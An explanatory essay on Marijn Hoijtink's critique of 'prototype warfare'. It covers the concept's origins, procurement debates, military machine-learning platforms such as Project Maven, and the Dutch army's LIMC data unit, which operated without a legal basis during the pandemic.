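# Marijn Hoijtink on prototype warfare and military experimentation

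## What prototype warfare means and why armed forces want it

Prototype warfare is a concept in which armed forces field small numbers of unfinished systems and improve them through use, instead of waiting for a finished product that can be mass-produced. The idea dates from the late 1990s and gained support in Western armed forces after about 2017, as they looked for faster ways to adopt artificial intelligence, drones and other technology from commercial firms.

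Marijn Hoijtink is a research professor in international relations at the University of Antwerp, where she studies military technology and leads a project on the role of platform companies such as Google and Amazon in war. Her article *‘Prototype warfare’* (2022), in the European Journal of International Security, traces the concept through American, British and Dutch military writing and argues that it is part of a larger change in which war becomes a continuous experiment. The soldiers and officials who favour the concept start with a more mundane complaint about how armed forces buy things.

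### Two ways to buy a drone

Acquisition is how a defence ministry specifies, tests, buys and accepts equipment. Conventionally, officials first write down what the equipment must do, often years ahead. Companies bid, the winner develops the system, and testers check it against the specification before any unit receives it. By then the design is fixed, and the people who will use it have little chance to change it.

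A prototype is an early working version of a system, built to learn from before the design is final. *The Importance of Early Prototyping in Defense Research, Engineering, Acquisition, and Sustainment*, from the US defence information centre DSIAC, uses the word more broadly to include a sketch, a hardware mock-up or software with only basic functions. Conventional programmes also build prototypes but keep them with engineers and testers, whereas prototype warfare gives them to military units.

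An army buying a small reconnaissance drone for its infantry by the conventional route might spend two years writing the requirement, two on the competition, three on development and one on acceptance tests (the timings are invented for illustration). In year eight it receives 500 identical drones, with manuals, spares and a safety certificate. If the enemy learned in year five to jam the radio link that the requirement specified, all 500 are vulnerable to jamming.

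On the prototype route, the army buys ten drones from each of three firms and gives them to one battalion in month four. One model fails in rain and another is too loud. The third flies well until a jammer brings it down, and its maker changes the radio within weeks. In month eighteen the army orders 200 of the repaired model and expects to replace it three years later. The army has also discarded twenty drones, used a lot of the battalion's training time, and asked soldiers to rely on aircraft that nobody had fully tested.

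### From Leonhard to the British Army

Robert Leonhard, a US Army lieutenant colonel, coined the term "prototype warfare" in his 1998 book *The Principles of War for the Information Age*. He argued that in the industrial age, technology changed slowly enough for a country to choose a design and mass-produce it. He expected future advances to come "at a tempo that disallows mass production", so armies would need limited runs of weapons tailored to particular missions. Hoijtink places the book among the 1990s debates about network-centric warfare, the doctrine that forces linked by computers could coordinate without massing in one place. Leonhard expected such networks to let commanders strike in patterns an enemy could not anticipate.

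The idea was then mostly neglected until July 2017, when Robert Kozloski, an analyst in the US Navy Department, took it up in *The Path to Prototype Warfare*, an essay for the defence website War on the Rocks. Pentagon planning depends on forecasting threats, and Kozloski worried that this was likely to be harder than it had been against the slow-moving Soviet Union. He borrowed a distinction from Stephen Rosen's work on military innovation. One way to cope with uncertainty is to buy something adaptable that stays useful for decades, such as an aircraft carrier. The other is to buy information by developing several weapons as far as the prototype, testing them, and delaying mass production until the need is clear. The United States did this with guided missiles in the late 1940s and moved to full production when the Korean War came. Kozloski added the proposal that the prototypes themselves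 be sent to war, as one-off weapons that might catch an opponent unprepared.

Peter Layton, a reserve group captain in the Royal Australian Air Force, developed the concept most fully. Layton (2018), in *Prototype Warfare, Innovation and the Fourth Industrial Age*, divided it into two phases. In the first, units test prototypes in a programme of experiments. Prototypes that prove useless are dropped, but the lessons are kept on record. In the second, a prototype that meets a real need goes into limited production, enters service quickly and is soon replaced by an improved version or a different system. Layton wanted these cheap, simple, short-lived systems to make up a small part of a force that still relied on proven equipment. He cited the German army of 1940 as a precedent. By his figure, only 10 to 15 per cent of that force had innovative equipment, and much of the rest used horse-drawn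 wagons.

The British Army was using the phrase by November 2018, when its head, General Mark Carleton-Smith, called prototype warfare a "democratized approach to experimentation and innovation" in a magazine foreword that Hoijtink quotes. That year the army also spent four weeks trying out more than 70 prototype drones and ground robots on Salisbury Plain, according to Shephard Media's *British Army begins Autonomous Warrior exercise*. In June 2019 Arnel David, Jason Buckley and Toby Whitmarsh, who worked on strategy for the army's leadership, wrote in Wavell Room's *Prototype Warfare* that the army was "embracing" the concept. They focus less on equipment than Layton does. They call prototype warfare a mindset, and define it as an approach to routine activity that "seeks to mimic the pace and intensity of wartime transformation" by putting experiment and adaptation first. They say that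 units should "fail early and fail small", and that soldiers' needs should determine which technology is adopted, because at present inventors and firms tend to promote technology to soldiers instead.

Whitmarsh and David had used the same definition two weeks earlier in War Room, the online journal of the US Army War College, with a note that the views were their own. The army's official language was similar. Hoijtink quotes a web page on which the army promises competitive advantage "via trial and error and adaptation", and by the end of 2021 Lieutenant General Tickell had told Cyber Magazine (2021) that the army used the phrase "more and more".

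Industry was promoting the idea at the same time. In May 2019 QinetiQ, a British defence company, published *Deploying Prototype Warfare*, which defined the concept as "experimentation in contact", meaning the use in live operations of equipment that forces would not normally consider ready. The report recommends a good deal of testing, evaluation and technical support, all of which QinetiQ sells to armed forces. It is also more cautious than the slogan, advising forces to introduce new equipment in easier settings before harsher ones. It says the equipment should supplement what units already have, so that soldiers can fall back on familiar methods when a prototype breaks.

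### What the advocates promise

The most common complaint about military procurement is that it is slow. Edward Stringer, a retired air marshal, told the House of Commons Defence Committee's *One-off Session on the Future of Warfare* in February 2026 that officials try to work out exactly what they need and then spend ten years building it. He said this was "not going to work", according to UK Defence Journal's *UK defence must move beyond steel era procurement MPs told*. He wanted to adopt the software industry's practice of releasing a "minimum viable product", a version just good enough to use, and to send soldiers' findings back to the maker. Everitt's *Speed as strategy*, a paper for the Henry Jackson Society, a London think tank, makes a narrower and stronger complaint. It argues that Britain's acquisition system still suits the submarines, combat aircraft and large warships it was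 designed for. The trouble came when officials also applied it to drones, electronic warfare and software, which Ukrainian units were changing within weeks.

Prototype warfare is supposed to cost less because 3D printing and other methods make small batches affordable, and because each weapon is built for one job. A vehicle that must cope with cities, deserts and mountains needs exotic and expensive engineering, which three simpler vehicles might avoid. *Mission Engineering and Prototype Warfare*, a paper for a 2018 US symposium on ground vehicles, therefore proposes small batches tailored to a specific theatre instead of large common fleets. Kozloski says only that prototypes "may" cost less.

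Kaushal and Louth (2026) offer firmer evidence in *Prototype Warfare in the Maritime Domain*, a study for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. They cite American research in which costs fell for projects that tested a prototype in realistic conditions before the programme formally began. In their own sample of 50 acquisition cases from several countries, early operational testing was more strongly associated with faster entry into service than financing or changes in requirements were. They warn that they could not properly measure each programme's complexity, which matters because simple systems are both easier to test early and quicker to finish. Both findings concern testing before a commitment to buy, so neither shows that units fight better with unfinished equipment.

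The most directly military argument for prototype warfare is surprise. Layton points out that an enemy who meets a new system knows little about it and may have no tactic ready, and that a countermeasure that works against one prototype will probably fail against the next. Commanders can also risk a cheap drone where they would hold back an expensive aircraft. But QinetiQ concedes that prototypes add to maintenance work, and warns of "adoption fatigue" among soldiers who must keep learning new systems. The method is not limited to Western forces. Layton's example of a group already practising it is Islamic State, which designed and manufactured its own munitions in Iraq.

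Advocates add that rivals are already experimenting. When the concept was discussed at RUSI's land warfare conference in June 2019, panellists described Russia as using Syria as a laboratory for new equipment, and Wavell Room's *RUSI LWC 2019* (2019) judged that this gave Moscow "a fairly decisive edge". Later events undermined that judgement. By the end of 2022, according to Kaushal and Louth, Russia had found that it lacked the missiles for its planned way of striking Ukraine and had to improvise with cheap Iranian drones. Questioners at the conference were doubtful for a different reason, as they thought the army already had plenty of new ideas but was too slow to spread the good ones.

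Finally, soldiers find faults and uses that laboratories miss. David, Buckley and Whitmarsh describe a unit abroad that could not move freely because of a new threat. An appeal for ideas produced a remedy built from sensors and robotics, which the unit tested and used at once. The three writers say it saved lives, but they withhold the details for security, so outsiders cannot check the story. Older cases are easier to verify. In Normandy in 1944, American units modified their own vehicles to break through the hedgerows. This is good evidence for letting soldiers modify their equipment, but rather weak evidence for Leonhard's claim that mass production is outdated, because the vehicles were mass-produced.

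### The Royal Navy's problem

Kaushal and Louth's paper is the most developed recent argument for prototype warfare. Subsea Craft, a small British company that makes vessels for covert operations, supported the research and is its only full case study. Louth is a non-executive director of the company, and its chair, the former defence secretary Penny Mordaunt, wrote the foreword. The paper declares these interests and went through blind peer review. It also draws on 15 interviews and a workshop with naval and industry specialists.

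Its starting point is that the Royal Navy has to do "too much, with too little": more missions and theatres, few ships, a tight budget. Navies in that position have tried building ships that can do everything, adopting a new theory of how to win, or covering the lesser tasks with cheap vessels. Each has gone wrong somewhere. The French navy of the late nineteenth century bet on torpedo boats and commerce raiding and ended up, in one admiral's words, with "a fleet of experiments". The US Navy's littoral combat ship was supposed to change roles by swapping modules; its costs ballooned and many of the roles proved hard to deliver. (Kozloski had listed the same ship as a precedent for limited production.)

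Kaushal and Louth propose leaving the hull alone and experimenting with what goes on and around it. A warship serves for decades, but its sensors, drones and containerised weapons can change quickly, and software increasingly determines how well they work. That software improves with data from use, so a sailor who operates an immature underwater drone is both consuming a product and producing the data to improve it. The paper calls such a person a "prosumer", a word it takes from Layton, who took it from the futurists Alvin and Heidi Toffler.

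The navy should therefore offer start-ups crews, test ships and data rather than money. A start-up can find money elsewhere, the authors argue, but only armed forces can use its product in realistic military conditions. Private investors should carry the early risk, above all family offices, which manage the fortunes of wealthy families. Subsea Craft developed its main vessel, which travels fast on the surface and then submerges, entirely with money from this kind of investor. This shows that one family was willing to pay for one prototype, but it is an open question whether many would.

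The state invests later, once a prototype has been shown to work and the navy needs it in quantity. Australia did roughly this with Ghost Shark, an uncrewed submarine from the American company Anduril, when it helped finance the production facilities. Kaushal and Louth would go further and have the state own part of the factories. Their answer to the fleet of experiments is this selective scaling, in which the navy tries many things, standardises the few that work and scraps the rest.

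The obstacles they name are institutional. The senior official responsible for a programme can face personal liability for bypassing the usual process, and so has good reason to be cautious. Rapid experiments waste money by design, but the ministry has to show value for every pound. Small firms attend naval exercises, but organisers often keep their equipment away from the main event for safety, so the firms learn little. Many also lack the security clearances they would need to see the results. The authors propose that the institution take over liability for selected fast-track projects, turn patrol vessels into test beds, and pay sailors extra for risky trials, as the navy already pays its divers by the dive.

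Experiments are only useful if bad designs fail, but peacetime seldom produces the unplanned failures that expose a wrong assumption, and this obstacle is harder to remove through legislation. Kaushal and Louth fear "mutation without selection", a growing stock of prototypes with no reliable way to choose among them. As a remedy, they suggest more realistic exercises and shared test ranges. General Carleton-Smith had already proposed a more demanding test in the 2018 foreword, writing that deployed operations would become "the ultimate laboratories for innovation". Hoijtink objects to extending experimentation to deployed operations.

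## Hoijtink's argument that war is becoming a continuous experiment

Hoijtink spends little time on whether prototype warfare gets better equipment to soldiers. Her concern is what happens to war once armed forces regard it as a place to learn. She treats the concept as a sign of a new regime of warfare, meaning a largely shared set of ideas, practices and technologies that organises how armed forces fight in a given period. She calls this regime the experimental way of warfare, and her argument for it has six steps:

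1. Armed forces now experiment almost everywhere: in training, in buying equipment and in combat. They do so with start-ups and venture capitalists as well as their usual suppliers.
2. What they mean by an experiment has changed. A scientist controls the conditions and repeats the test to see whether the result holds. The newer kind is speculative: people try something because of what it might lead to, and accept risk and failure as part of the attempt.
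3. Any result then counts as useful data. A success is a reason to go on, and a failure is a reason to design a better experiment.
4. Evidence that a technology does not work therefore loses its force as criticism, because its sponsors can point to lessons learned or to the next version. Legal and ethical critics meet a similar reply, that the project is only an experiment.
5. Military intervention comes to look like an opportunity to learn. Wars become "endless and everywhere" because the machinery of experimentation needs constant use.
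6. The people who live where the experiments take place, "over there", bear the failures.

Hoijtink's evidence consists of policy documents, speeches, blogs, defence magazines, recordings of trade-show panels and some internal Dutch files. These sources show how officers describe their work, so they support the claim that officers have adopted a looser idea of experiment. They are much weaker evidence about why governments go to war. The 2022 article gives no case of a government intervening somewhere to try out equipment. The closest it comes is a footnote on the Dutch army's ambition to experiment in conflict settings such as the Sahel, partly because it has more legal room there. Hoijtink makes this part of the argument partly by asking how anyone could resist intervention once fighting is itself an experiment and failure is instructive.

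The phrase "over there" also fits her main case awkwardly, because LIMC, the Dutch army's experimental data unit, collected information about people in the Netherlands. Hoijtink herself notes that this reverses the pattern scholars more often describe, in which armed forces test technology in poorer countries and then bring it home.

### Bousquet's four regimes

The idea of a regime comes from Antoine Bousquet's book *The Scientific Way of Warfare*. Bousquet argues that since the eighteenth century armies have organised themselves around the leading scientific ideas of their day, and that each set of ideas had its characteristic machine. The clock stood for mechanistic warfare, in which drilled soldiers moved like parts of a machine. The engine stood for thermodynamic warfare, in which industrial armies tried to release as much energy as possible against the enemy. The computer stood for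 cybernetic warfare, in which armies hoped to control events through information and feedback. The network stands for chaoplexic warfare, which Bousquet names after chaos and complexity theory, and in which small units coordinate among themselves without waiting for orders from the centre.

Hoijtink adds a fifth regime to Bousquet's four. Bousquet gives her a reason to take a procurement slogan seriously, because if scientific ideas have reorganised armies four times, a new idea of what an experiment is might do so again. But the fifth regime does not quite match the others, since experimentation is a method, while mechanics and thermodynamics are theories about how the world works that gave armies a picture of battle. The version of experimentation that Hoijtink describes also owes more to business than to science.

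She also names no characteristic machine. The best candidate in the article is machine learning, software that finds patterns in data instead of following a programmer's rules. In a footnote, she cites the geographer Louise Amoore, who regards such algorithms as experimental in themselves. They work towards an answer by trial and error, and unstable conditions help them by providing more data to learn from.

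### Experiments that lead to more experiments

To explain why failure does not stop the process, Hoijtink borrows the anthropological term "experimentality", which means governing people through trials and pilot projects that keep generating further trials. Vinh-Kim Nguyen used the term in a 2009 study of mass HIV treatment programmes in Africa. Nguyen saw that the programmes began first and then needed evidence that they had been effective, whereas a programme would usually need evidence that the treatment works before it could begin. The military parallel is fairly close, since a battalion on the prototype route already has its drone and produces the evidence by using it.

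The other half of Hoijtink's argument comes from Michelle Murphy's *The Economization of Life* (2017). Murphy studied Bangladesh in the 1970s, where experts ran a "creative explosion" of trials and pilot projects. Experiments moved out of the laboratory and the clinic and became a way of carrying out development policy, and Bangladesh became a model for other countries. The projects often produced no measurable change, but this did not discredit them, because experts took a disappointing result as a reason to design a better experiment. Each round also maintained the staff, funds and procedures needed for the next, which Murphy calls "the infrastructure of the experiment itself".

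Hoijtink's claim is about institutions as well as language. The US Air Force set up a permanent office in 2016 to make experiments a regular practice, and the US Army's Project Convergence was running experiments every two weeks when she wrote. A new chief of staff would find it harder to close such an office than to stop talking about learning from failure, because the people in it have budgets and careers that depend on further trials.

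The comparison with development policy is weakened by the fact that the pilot projects in Bangladesh faced no enemy. In war, an opponent exploits bad designs, and the operators of a drone that cannot survive jamming soon find out. This difference matters more when a country is fighting for survival and suffers from its own mistakes. When a powerful state fights a weak opponent from a distance, its failed experiments may do it little damage and harm mainly local people, so Murphy's pattern could well hold. Hoijtink submitted the article in April 2021 and the journal accepted it a year later, so the wars that informed it are mostly of this distant kind. Kaushal and Louth feared "mutation without selection" in peacetime. Hoijtink's argument implies that selection can fail in wartime too, which is most believable where the experimenters are safe.

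### What armed forces took from the technology sector

Hoijtink traces the speculative kind of experiment partly to Silicon Valley, where entrepreneurs prize acting fast, taking risks and accepting or adapting to failure. This approach also involves continual optimisation. The "minimum viable product" that Stringer recommended is never really finished, because its maker keeps changing it. British officers use the same vocabulary when they tell units to "fail early and fail small".

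She returned to the subject in a section of *Myth, Power, and Agency* (2025), a collection of short essays on artificial intelligence and war by Csernatoni, Broeders and colleagues. She traces the American military's alliance with technology firms to the Third Offset Strategy, an Obama-era plan to preserve the country's military lead. As part of that plan, the Pentagon opened an innovation office in Silicon Valley. NATO later created an accelerator for start-ups and an investment fund. She adds that the experimental outlook predates these ties and extends beyond them. Other scholars have found it in humanitarian aid, medicine, migration control and geoengineering. One of them, Melinda Cooper, writes that the aim is no longer to control risk but "to generate entirely unexpected events" that might lead to innovations.

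Failure can do more serious harm once the method moves from software to weapons. A faulty app wastes a user's time, but the user can delete it and the company can fix it. A person whom faulty software marks as a target never chose to use it, and a later fix can't undo the harm to them. Much of Hoijtink's moral argument depends on this difference.

Optimisation is also hard to reconcile with valuing the unexpected. To optimise a system, its makers must know what they want to measure, whereas a speculative experimenter does not know in advance which result will prove valuable. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) published a separate critique of military targeting that focuses entirely on optimisation and objects to a model of war "ultimately premised on being entirely calculable". Hoijtink's experimenters, by contrast, thrive on uncertainty. Yet she also describes prototype warfare as an attempt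 to fulfil the old promise of "a fully legible and malleable battlefield". These descriptions can both be true if armed forces tolerate uncertainty about their tools in the hope of becoming certain about the enemy. But then failure should matter to them, because a tool that makes the battlefield no clearer has not served its purpose.

### From experiments to platforms

Continuous experimentation needs software that people can keep changing. *Machine Learning and the Platformization of the Military* (Hoijtink and Planqué-van Hardeveld, 2022) examines TensorFlow, a free machine-learning platform that Google released in 2015. TensorFlow supplies labelled data, ready-trained models and blocks of code that developers can combine and retrain. Without these, a developer who wants a program to recognise vehicles in photographs would have to collect and label images and train a model from scratch.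 Training can be very expensive, and one of Google's own image models took thousands of hours of processor time. Anyone may change a copy of the code, but Google's developers lead the process for approving new features in the main version, so the company keeps some control over a system it presents as open.

Hoijtink and Planqué-van Hardeveld use "platformization" to mean the spread of such platforms through the armed forces as the infrastructure for building and experimenting with machine learning. Data and tools become more centralized, while units far from the centre gain the means to make their own algorithms. American military writers imagine a "soldier coder" who reworks algorithms on or near the front line. Hoijtink and Planqué-van Hardeveld worry that this will spread algorithmic targeting to more units and battlefields. They also point out that volunteers who improve TensorFlow for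 other reasons end up contributing to military technology.

The study gives the clearest example in her work of failure leading to more experiment. When the first algorithms in Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for analysing drone video, performed badly, the team decided it needed a common platform for retraining them. Google provided TensorFlow and later withdrew, but demand for platforms continued. The Pentagon's artificial intelligence centre began building its own in 2019, the army and air force built others, and officials hoped to join them into a "fabric of platforms".

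One would expect this if Murphy's account were right, but also if engineers had simply found their tools inadequate and got better ones. Telling these explanations apart would require knowing how much the retrained algorithms improved, and whether anyone would have stopped the work if they hadn't. Jack Shanahan, the general in charge, said that they performed "better and better" with real-world data, but Hoijtink and Planqué-van Hardeveld had little public information to check his claim against.

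Fitzgerald (2025) has since taken up the idea of platformization in *Death by Data*, a study of how the United States uses metadata and location-tracking algorithms to select people for killing. Fitzgerald places these practices in a long history of violence, media technology and capitalism, which makes them look less like the start of a new period than Hoijtink's language of regimes suggests.

Hoijtink later turned from the software to the companies that sell it. *Platforms on the Frontline*, a 2025 essay she wrote with van der Kist for the international law blog Opinio Juris, describes how the American firms Anduril and Palantir are trying to become to defence what Facebook and Airbnb are to their own markets. Anduril makes hardware, or buys start-ups that make it, and connects it to Lattice, its software for combining data from many sensors. Palantir sends engineers to work with Pentagon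 staff and tailor its software to their needs. As more units and suppliers join a platform, it becomes more useful and more expensive to leave. Hoijtink and van der Kist expect new monopolies to follow, and doubt that states will easily control companies they depend on.

This is a forecast by analogy, and they acknowledge that most defence money still goes to the traditional contractors. The analogy is also imperfect because a defence ministry is a very large customer that can write open standards into a contract, which no individual Facebook user can do.

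If they are right, lock-in would help to explain why military experiments persist. An army might keep adjusting a disappointing system simply because replacing it would cost too much, and not because it has any special attitude to failure. But lock-in would also narrow the experiments, because a force that cannot change its software supplier can hardly discard systems as freely as Layton wanted, and can experiment only with what works on that supplier's platform. The continuous experiment might then become dependence on a few big firms, which is an old problem.

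Hoijtink has continued to write about the subject. Her publication list at the University of Antwerp includes "The rise of the tech oligarchy and its military entanglements: a platform approach" (2026), an article in *Science as Culture*, and a March 2026 newspaper piece whose Dutch title presents war as a digital service.

### How much of this is new

Hoijtink accepts that armies have always experimented. She cites colonial medicine, wartime experiments on human beings, the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, and the fashion for creative "design" methods during the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq. Kozloski's missile prototypes of the 1940s are another example. But she argues that experimentation now extends to a much wider range of military activity and of partners outside the armed forces, and that it has become "very much the end goal".

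Hoijtink's claim that military experimentation has spread is plausible, but she does not measure it. She would need a baseline, such as the share of units or budgets devoted to trials in 1944, 1985 and 2020. Instead, she lists recently founded American, British and Dutch offices, laboratories and test units. The list shows that armed forces have made experimentation a permanent peacetime activity, whereas units that improvise during a war stop when it ends.

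Her claim that experiment has become the goal is harder to accept, because the advocates she quotes nearly always want experiments to achieve something else. The British Army promises "competitive advantage" on its web page, and American officials want to get commercial technology into service faster. Hoijtink could answer that she is describing effects rather than intentions, since an office that exists to run experiments will keep running them. That answer is reasonable, but it turns a claim about a new way of thinking into a more familiar one about bureaucracies that perpetuate themselves.

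She also makes concessions that weaken the case for a fifth regime. In the 2022 article she says that prototype warfare makes no clear break with the doctrine of network-centric warfare, which belongs to the fourth regime in Bousquet's scheme. In the 2025 collection she calls the enthusiasm for experiment a restatement of a solution to the "enduring problem of military innovation". It is also unclear how widely armed forces share the outlook. *Innovating Algorithmic Warfare* (Gould, Hoijtink and colleagues, 2023) gives more attention to disputes among the civil and military actors involved, which would make the regime less settled than her earlier argument suggests.

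The 2025 essay is shorter and in some ways more convincing. Hoijtink restates her criticism that experimentation is largely immune to failure, then adds two concerns. The first is that experimentation blurs the line between developing a technology and using it in war, so risky or contested systems reach the battlefield while their long-term effects are unknown. The second is that it blurs the line between war and peace, because a force that improves its technology through combat has a reason to want opportunities for combat. Her main example is Ukraine, whose digital minister said he wanted to make the country "the world's tech R&D lab". The first concern does not depend on there being a fifth regime, and researchers can check it for each system by finding out what tests the system had passed before anyone used it in combat.

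Hoijtink is also more careful in this essay about the word "laboratory", and refers readers to a 2018 article by Machold that criticises its use for Israel and the Palestinian territories. This caution is sensible because arms companies like the word too. They use "tested in combat" as a selling point, so a critic who describes a war as a laboratory may be repeating their advertising.

### What would count against the argument

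Hoijtink's argument can be tested by observing how institutions respond to failed trials. The result of a trial can't disprove it, because she holds that success and failure both lead to more experiments. The argument would be untestable only if every institutional response counted as confirmation. Her article doesn't specify which responses would count against it, but its claims suggest some.

| Hoijtink's claim | What would count against it |
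|---|---|
| Failure leads to more experiments | After failed trials, armed forces often end the work and spend the money on proven equipment |
| Evidence of poor performance has little force | Soldiers, auditors or parliaments get systems withdrawn by showing that they do not work |
| Experiment has become an end in itself | Trials taper off once a design is good enough, and the design goes into large-scale production |
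| Intervention becomes a chance to learn | Government records show that testing played no part in decisions to send forces or keep them abroad |
| Others bear the failures | Losses from failed prototypes fall mainly on the force that is experimenting |

One cancelled programme would do little to refute Hoijtink, who says only that the experimental way of warfare is "largely" immune to failure. How often failure ends a programme, and whether officials decide beforehand what result would make them stop, matter more. The last row needs evidence about civilians as well as soldiers, which armed forces seldom publish.

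Even with good records, some cases will be ambiguous. Layton's rule was to drop useless prototypes and keep the lessons. A sceptic will say that the failed prototype is gone, while Hoijtink could say that its lessons will feed the next experiment. In the invented infantry drone example, two of the three models failed and the army bought the third, which is how a trial ought to work. If her theory covered that case too, it would describe any organisation that learns from its mistakes, which is neither specifically military nor worrying. So she needs the stronger reading, in which the experiments continue even though they aren't producing anything that works.

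Two of Hoijtink's own cases complicate her claim about criticism. She writes that armed forces often deflect legal and ethical objections by calling a project a "mere" experiment, but such objections had consequences in both cases. Google did not renew its Maven contract after its employees protested, although the programme continued without it, and the Dutch defence minister suspended LIMC's activities after a newspaper exposed them. Neither outcome came from critics showing that the technology performed badly, so the cases do not contradict what she says about effectiveness.

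## The evidence from the Netherlands, the United States, Britain and Ukraine

Hoijtink chose the United States, Britain and the Netherlands because she considers them important drivers of prototype warfare. Her 2022 article relies mostly on what officials and companies chose to say in public. She does not try to list every project, which she says would be extremely difficult because the projects keep changing and outsiders have little oversight of military practice.

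Studying the keenest countries is a reasonable way to learn what an experimental way of warfare looks like, but it can't show how many armed forces have adopted one. Strategy papers also tend to describe what their writers hope for. Hoijtink herself calls the Dutch ministry's term for prototyping, "short-cyclical innovation", a buzzword. LIMC, the Dutch army's data unit, is the best case for comparing the language of experiment with what people did, because the defence ministry released hundreds of internal emails and orders after a request from the newspaper NRC Handelsblad.

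### How the Dutch army set up LIMC

Dutch army commanders had wanted their own capacity to collect and analyse information since about 2016, because they found the military intelligence service too focused on strategic questions to help them in the field. In December 2019 the army's intelligence command created an open-source intelligence company to collect and analyse material that anyone can find, such as public social media posts. Dutch soldiers have a broad mandate to do this during operations abroad. At home, European data-protection law restricts it, and the army had neither a legal task of this kind nor a request for help from a civil authority.

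The company's commander wanted a launch event to show that the army "keeps up with the times", as Gould and colleagues found in the released files. The ministry's lawyers objected, and the army launched the company without publicity.

The army was also planning a larger centre. In late February 2020 one of its lawyers warned that the planned work would need the minister's approval. The warning appears in *Grondslag gezocht* (roughly, "Legal basis wanted"), the report of the Onderzoekscommissie LIMC, an independent commission under Harm Brouwer. Within weeks the country was in lockdown, and on 19 March 2020 the army's commander ordered the creation of LIMC. Hoijtink's article attributes the order to the commander of all the armed forces and at one point dates it to 2021, but her footnote gives the 2020 date.

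The original order was for LIMC to help the army understand the crisis so that it could support civil authorities. A day later the head of the army's support command widened the order, so that LIMC would also write reports for civilian decision-makers and be an experimental unit. The commission concluded that the army's leaders had not grasped the legal problems this double purpose would cause. Everyone in the blocked intelligence company moved to the new unit, which worked from the same barracks.

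### Eight months without a legal basis

LIMC sent its first report on 25 March. The early reports covered infections and intensive-care beds, and the commission judged them useful at a time when nobody had a clear picture of the hospitals. From April the reports also covered arson attacks on 5G masts, pressure on food banks and whether young people were obeying the rules. By June LIMC was producing a separate weekly report on disinformation. Hoijtink writes that LIMC gathered data on subjects including anti-vaccination groups, QAnon, opponents of 5G and the Dutch Black Lives Matter movement. A police recipient of a special report on a planned demonstration in The Hague replied that it was impressive and asked LIMC to add a colleague to the mailing list.

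To follow public opinion, the analysts used Meltwater, a commercial tool built for marketing. A user enters terms such as "lockdown" and "prime minister", and the software searches news and social media, shows which words occur alongside those terms, and calculates whether the tone is positive or negative. LIMC's staff thought this was legal because they did not consult social media profiles directly. The commission found that LIMC did most of its processing of personal data in Meltwater.

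Lawyers had warned from the start. The legal basis was "razor thin at best", according to one message in the released files, and officers of increasingly high rank responded by asking the lawyers to be constructive. The army tried to obtain a formal request for help from the national counter-terrorism coordinator, the police or the regional safety authorities. A request from any of them might have made the work lawful, but all three attempts failed. LIMC carried on, and by late August its mailing list had 94 addresses.

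The lawyers and policy officials who had objected were not on that list. For months they discussed whether LIMC might be allowed to begin work on disinformation, unaware that it had already begun. They found out in July, when a report reached the defence ministry through the interior ministry. A meeting in late August produced no formal minutes, and participants left with different ideas of what they had agreed. Some believed that LIMC would stop altogether, but it only stopped sending reports outside the ministry. Officials drafted several notes to warn the minister, Ank Bijleveld, but none reached her.

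NRC Handelsblad exposed the unit in mid-November 2020. The ministry had told the newspaper that LIMC needed no additional legal basis. Its letter to parliament, *Verwerking en bescherming persoonsgegevens* (Ministerie van Defensie, 2021), later blamed that answer on poor internal coordination. On 27 November 2020, Bijleveld announced that she had halted the collection and analysis of information.

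Hoijtink writes that Bijleveld defended LIMC as merely "experimental in character", as if this made a legal basis irrelevant. That is close to the ministry's first reaction, but Bijleveld's own letter of 27 November, the Ministerie van Defensie's *Verwerking en bescherming persoonsgegevens* (2020), is more mixed. In it, she explains LIMC as part of a process of trial and error, but adds that experiments must obey the law and admits that no civil authority had asked for help.

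The "experiment" label made things worse in parliament. According to the record of the Tweede Kamer, the Dutch lower house, the liberal member Belhaj accused the ministry in the May 2021 debate of running a military operation on Dutch soil under the guise of an experiment. Bijleveld apologised in the same debate, and parliament demanded an independent inquiry. The ministry first offered its own timeline, with 220 documents attached, but members insisted that outsiders investigate. The commission began work in July 2022.

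### Two explanations of the same files

The commission's main finding was that LIMC's work was unlawful even where it involved no personal data, because the armed forces had deployed themselves inside the country without a government decision. Its findings on surveillance were milder than the newspaper's headline, which said that the army was keeping an eye on its own population. The commission estimated that LIMC had processed personal data on a limited scale, and found no sign that analysts had searched for particular individuals or kept profiles of them. But some reports on disinformation contained individuals' political opinions, taken from news stories.

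Gould, Hoijtink, Martine Jaarsma and Jack Davies were more interested in how the unit kept going despite so much opposition. They coded 1,600 pages of the released documents and identified three "logics" that sustained LIMC. The first was entrepreneurialism, a belief that bureaucracy stifles innovation and that soldiers should act like start-up founders. The second was informality. LIMC's staff made deals through personal contacts and in meetings on military bases while the objectors were at home in lockdown. The third was experimentation, which let the staff try things and which the ministry later used as an excuse.

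These are plausible readings of the emails, and the informality is especially well documented. But it is doubtful how much of a discovery they are. The article presents the three elements as derived inductively from the material. Yet the project page of Intimacies of Remote Warfare, the Utrecht research group to which Gould and Davies belong, lists the same three as the defining features of prototype warfare in general. LIMC is therefore more useful as an illustration of the concept than as a test of it.

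The commission instead blames outdated rules, rivalry between the army and the ministry, poor professional judgement and the pressure of the pandemic. On this account LIMC survived because people left objectors off mailing lists and failed to send memos, which also happens in organisations that have nothing to do with prototype warfare. The army also wrote in its progress reports that the pandemic task determined how LIMC worked in practice. This fits poorly with Hoijtink's view that the pandemic was "merely" a perfect crisis for an army that wanted to experiment.

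Even so, some of the commission's findings support her. It concluded that the army's leaders had called LIMC an experiment without mapping the legal risks or arranging proper controls. Nobody had set a point at which to pause or stop during the long search for a legal basis. By May 2020, two months after the unit was founded and before the first progress report, the commanders responsible had agreed that they wanted to keep it. If they had already decided to continue, it is hard to see what result could have changed their minds.

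### The American, British and Dutch programmes

Evidence from the other programmes is thinner. Project Maven, the Pentagon's drone-video programme, is the most important of these because it was used in war. General Shanahan said that it marked the beginning of prototype warfare and should be the "spark that kindles the flame front" for artificial intelligence in the rest of the department. Gould and colleagues write that eight months after the project's launch in 2017, its algorithms were helping to produce intelligence for drone missions against Islamic State.

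Maven went from a pilot to a regular Pentagon programme in 2023, and NATO bought a version of the software from Palantir in 2025. This history is consistent with Hoijtink's description of a project that continued despite poor early results. It also fits the advocates' view that prototypes should enter regular service once they work.

The other American examples are mostly institutions. The Defense Innovation Unit, formerly the Defense Innovation Unit Experimental, still buys from commercial firms. It uses contracts called Other Transactions to pay for prototypes without following most of the usual acquisition rules. Army Futures Command, which ran the US Army's Project Convergence and its annual demonstration, merged into a new Transformation and Training Command in October 2025. The US Air Force's innovation unit, AFWERX, has its own investment fund for young companies.

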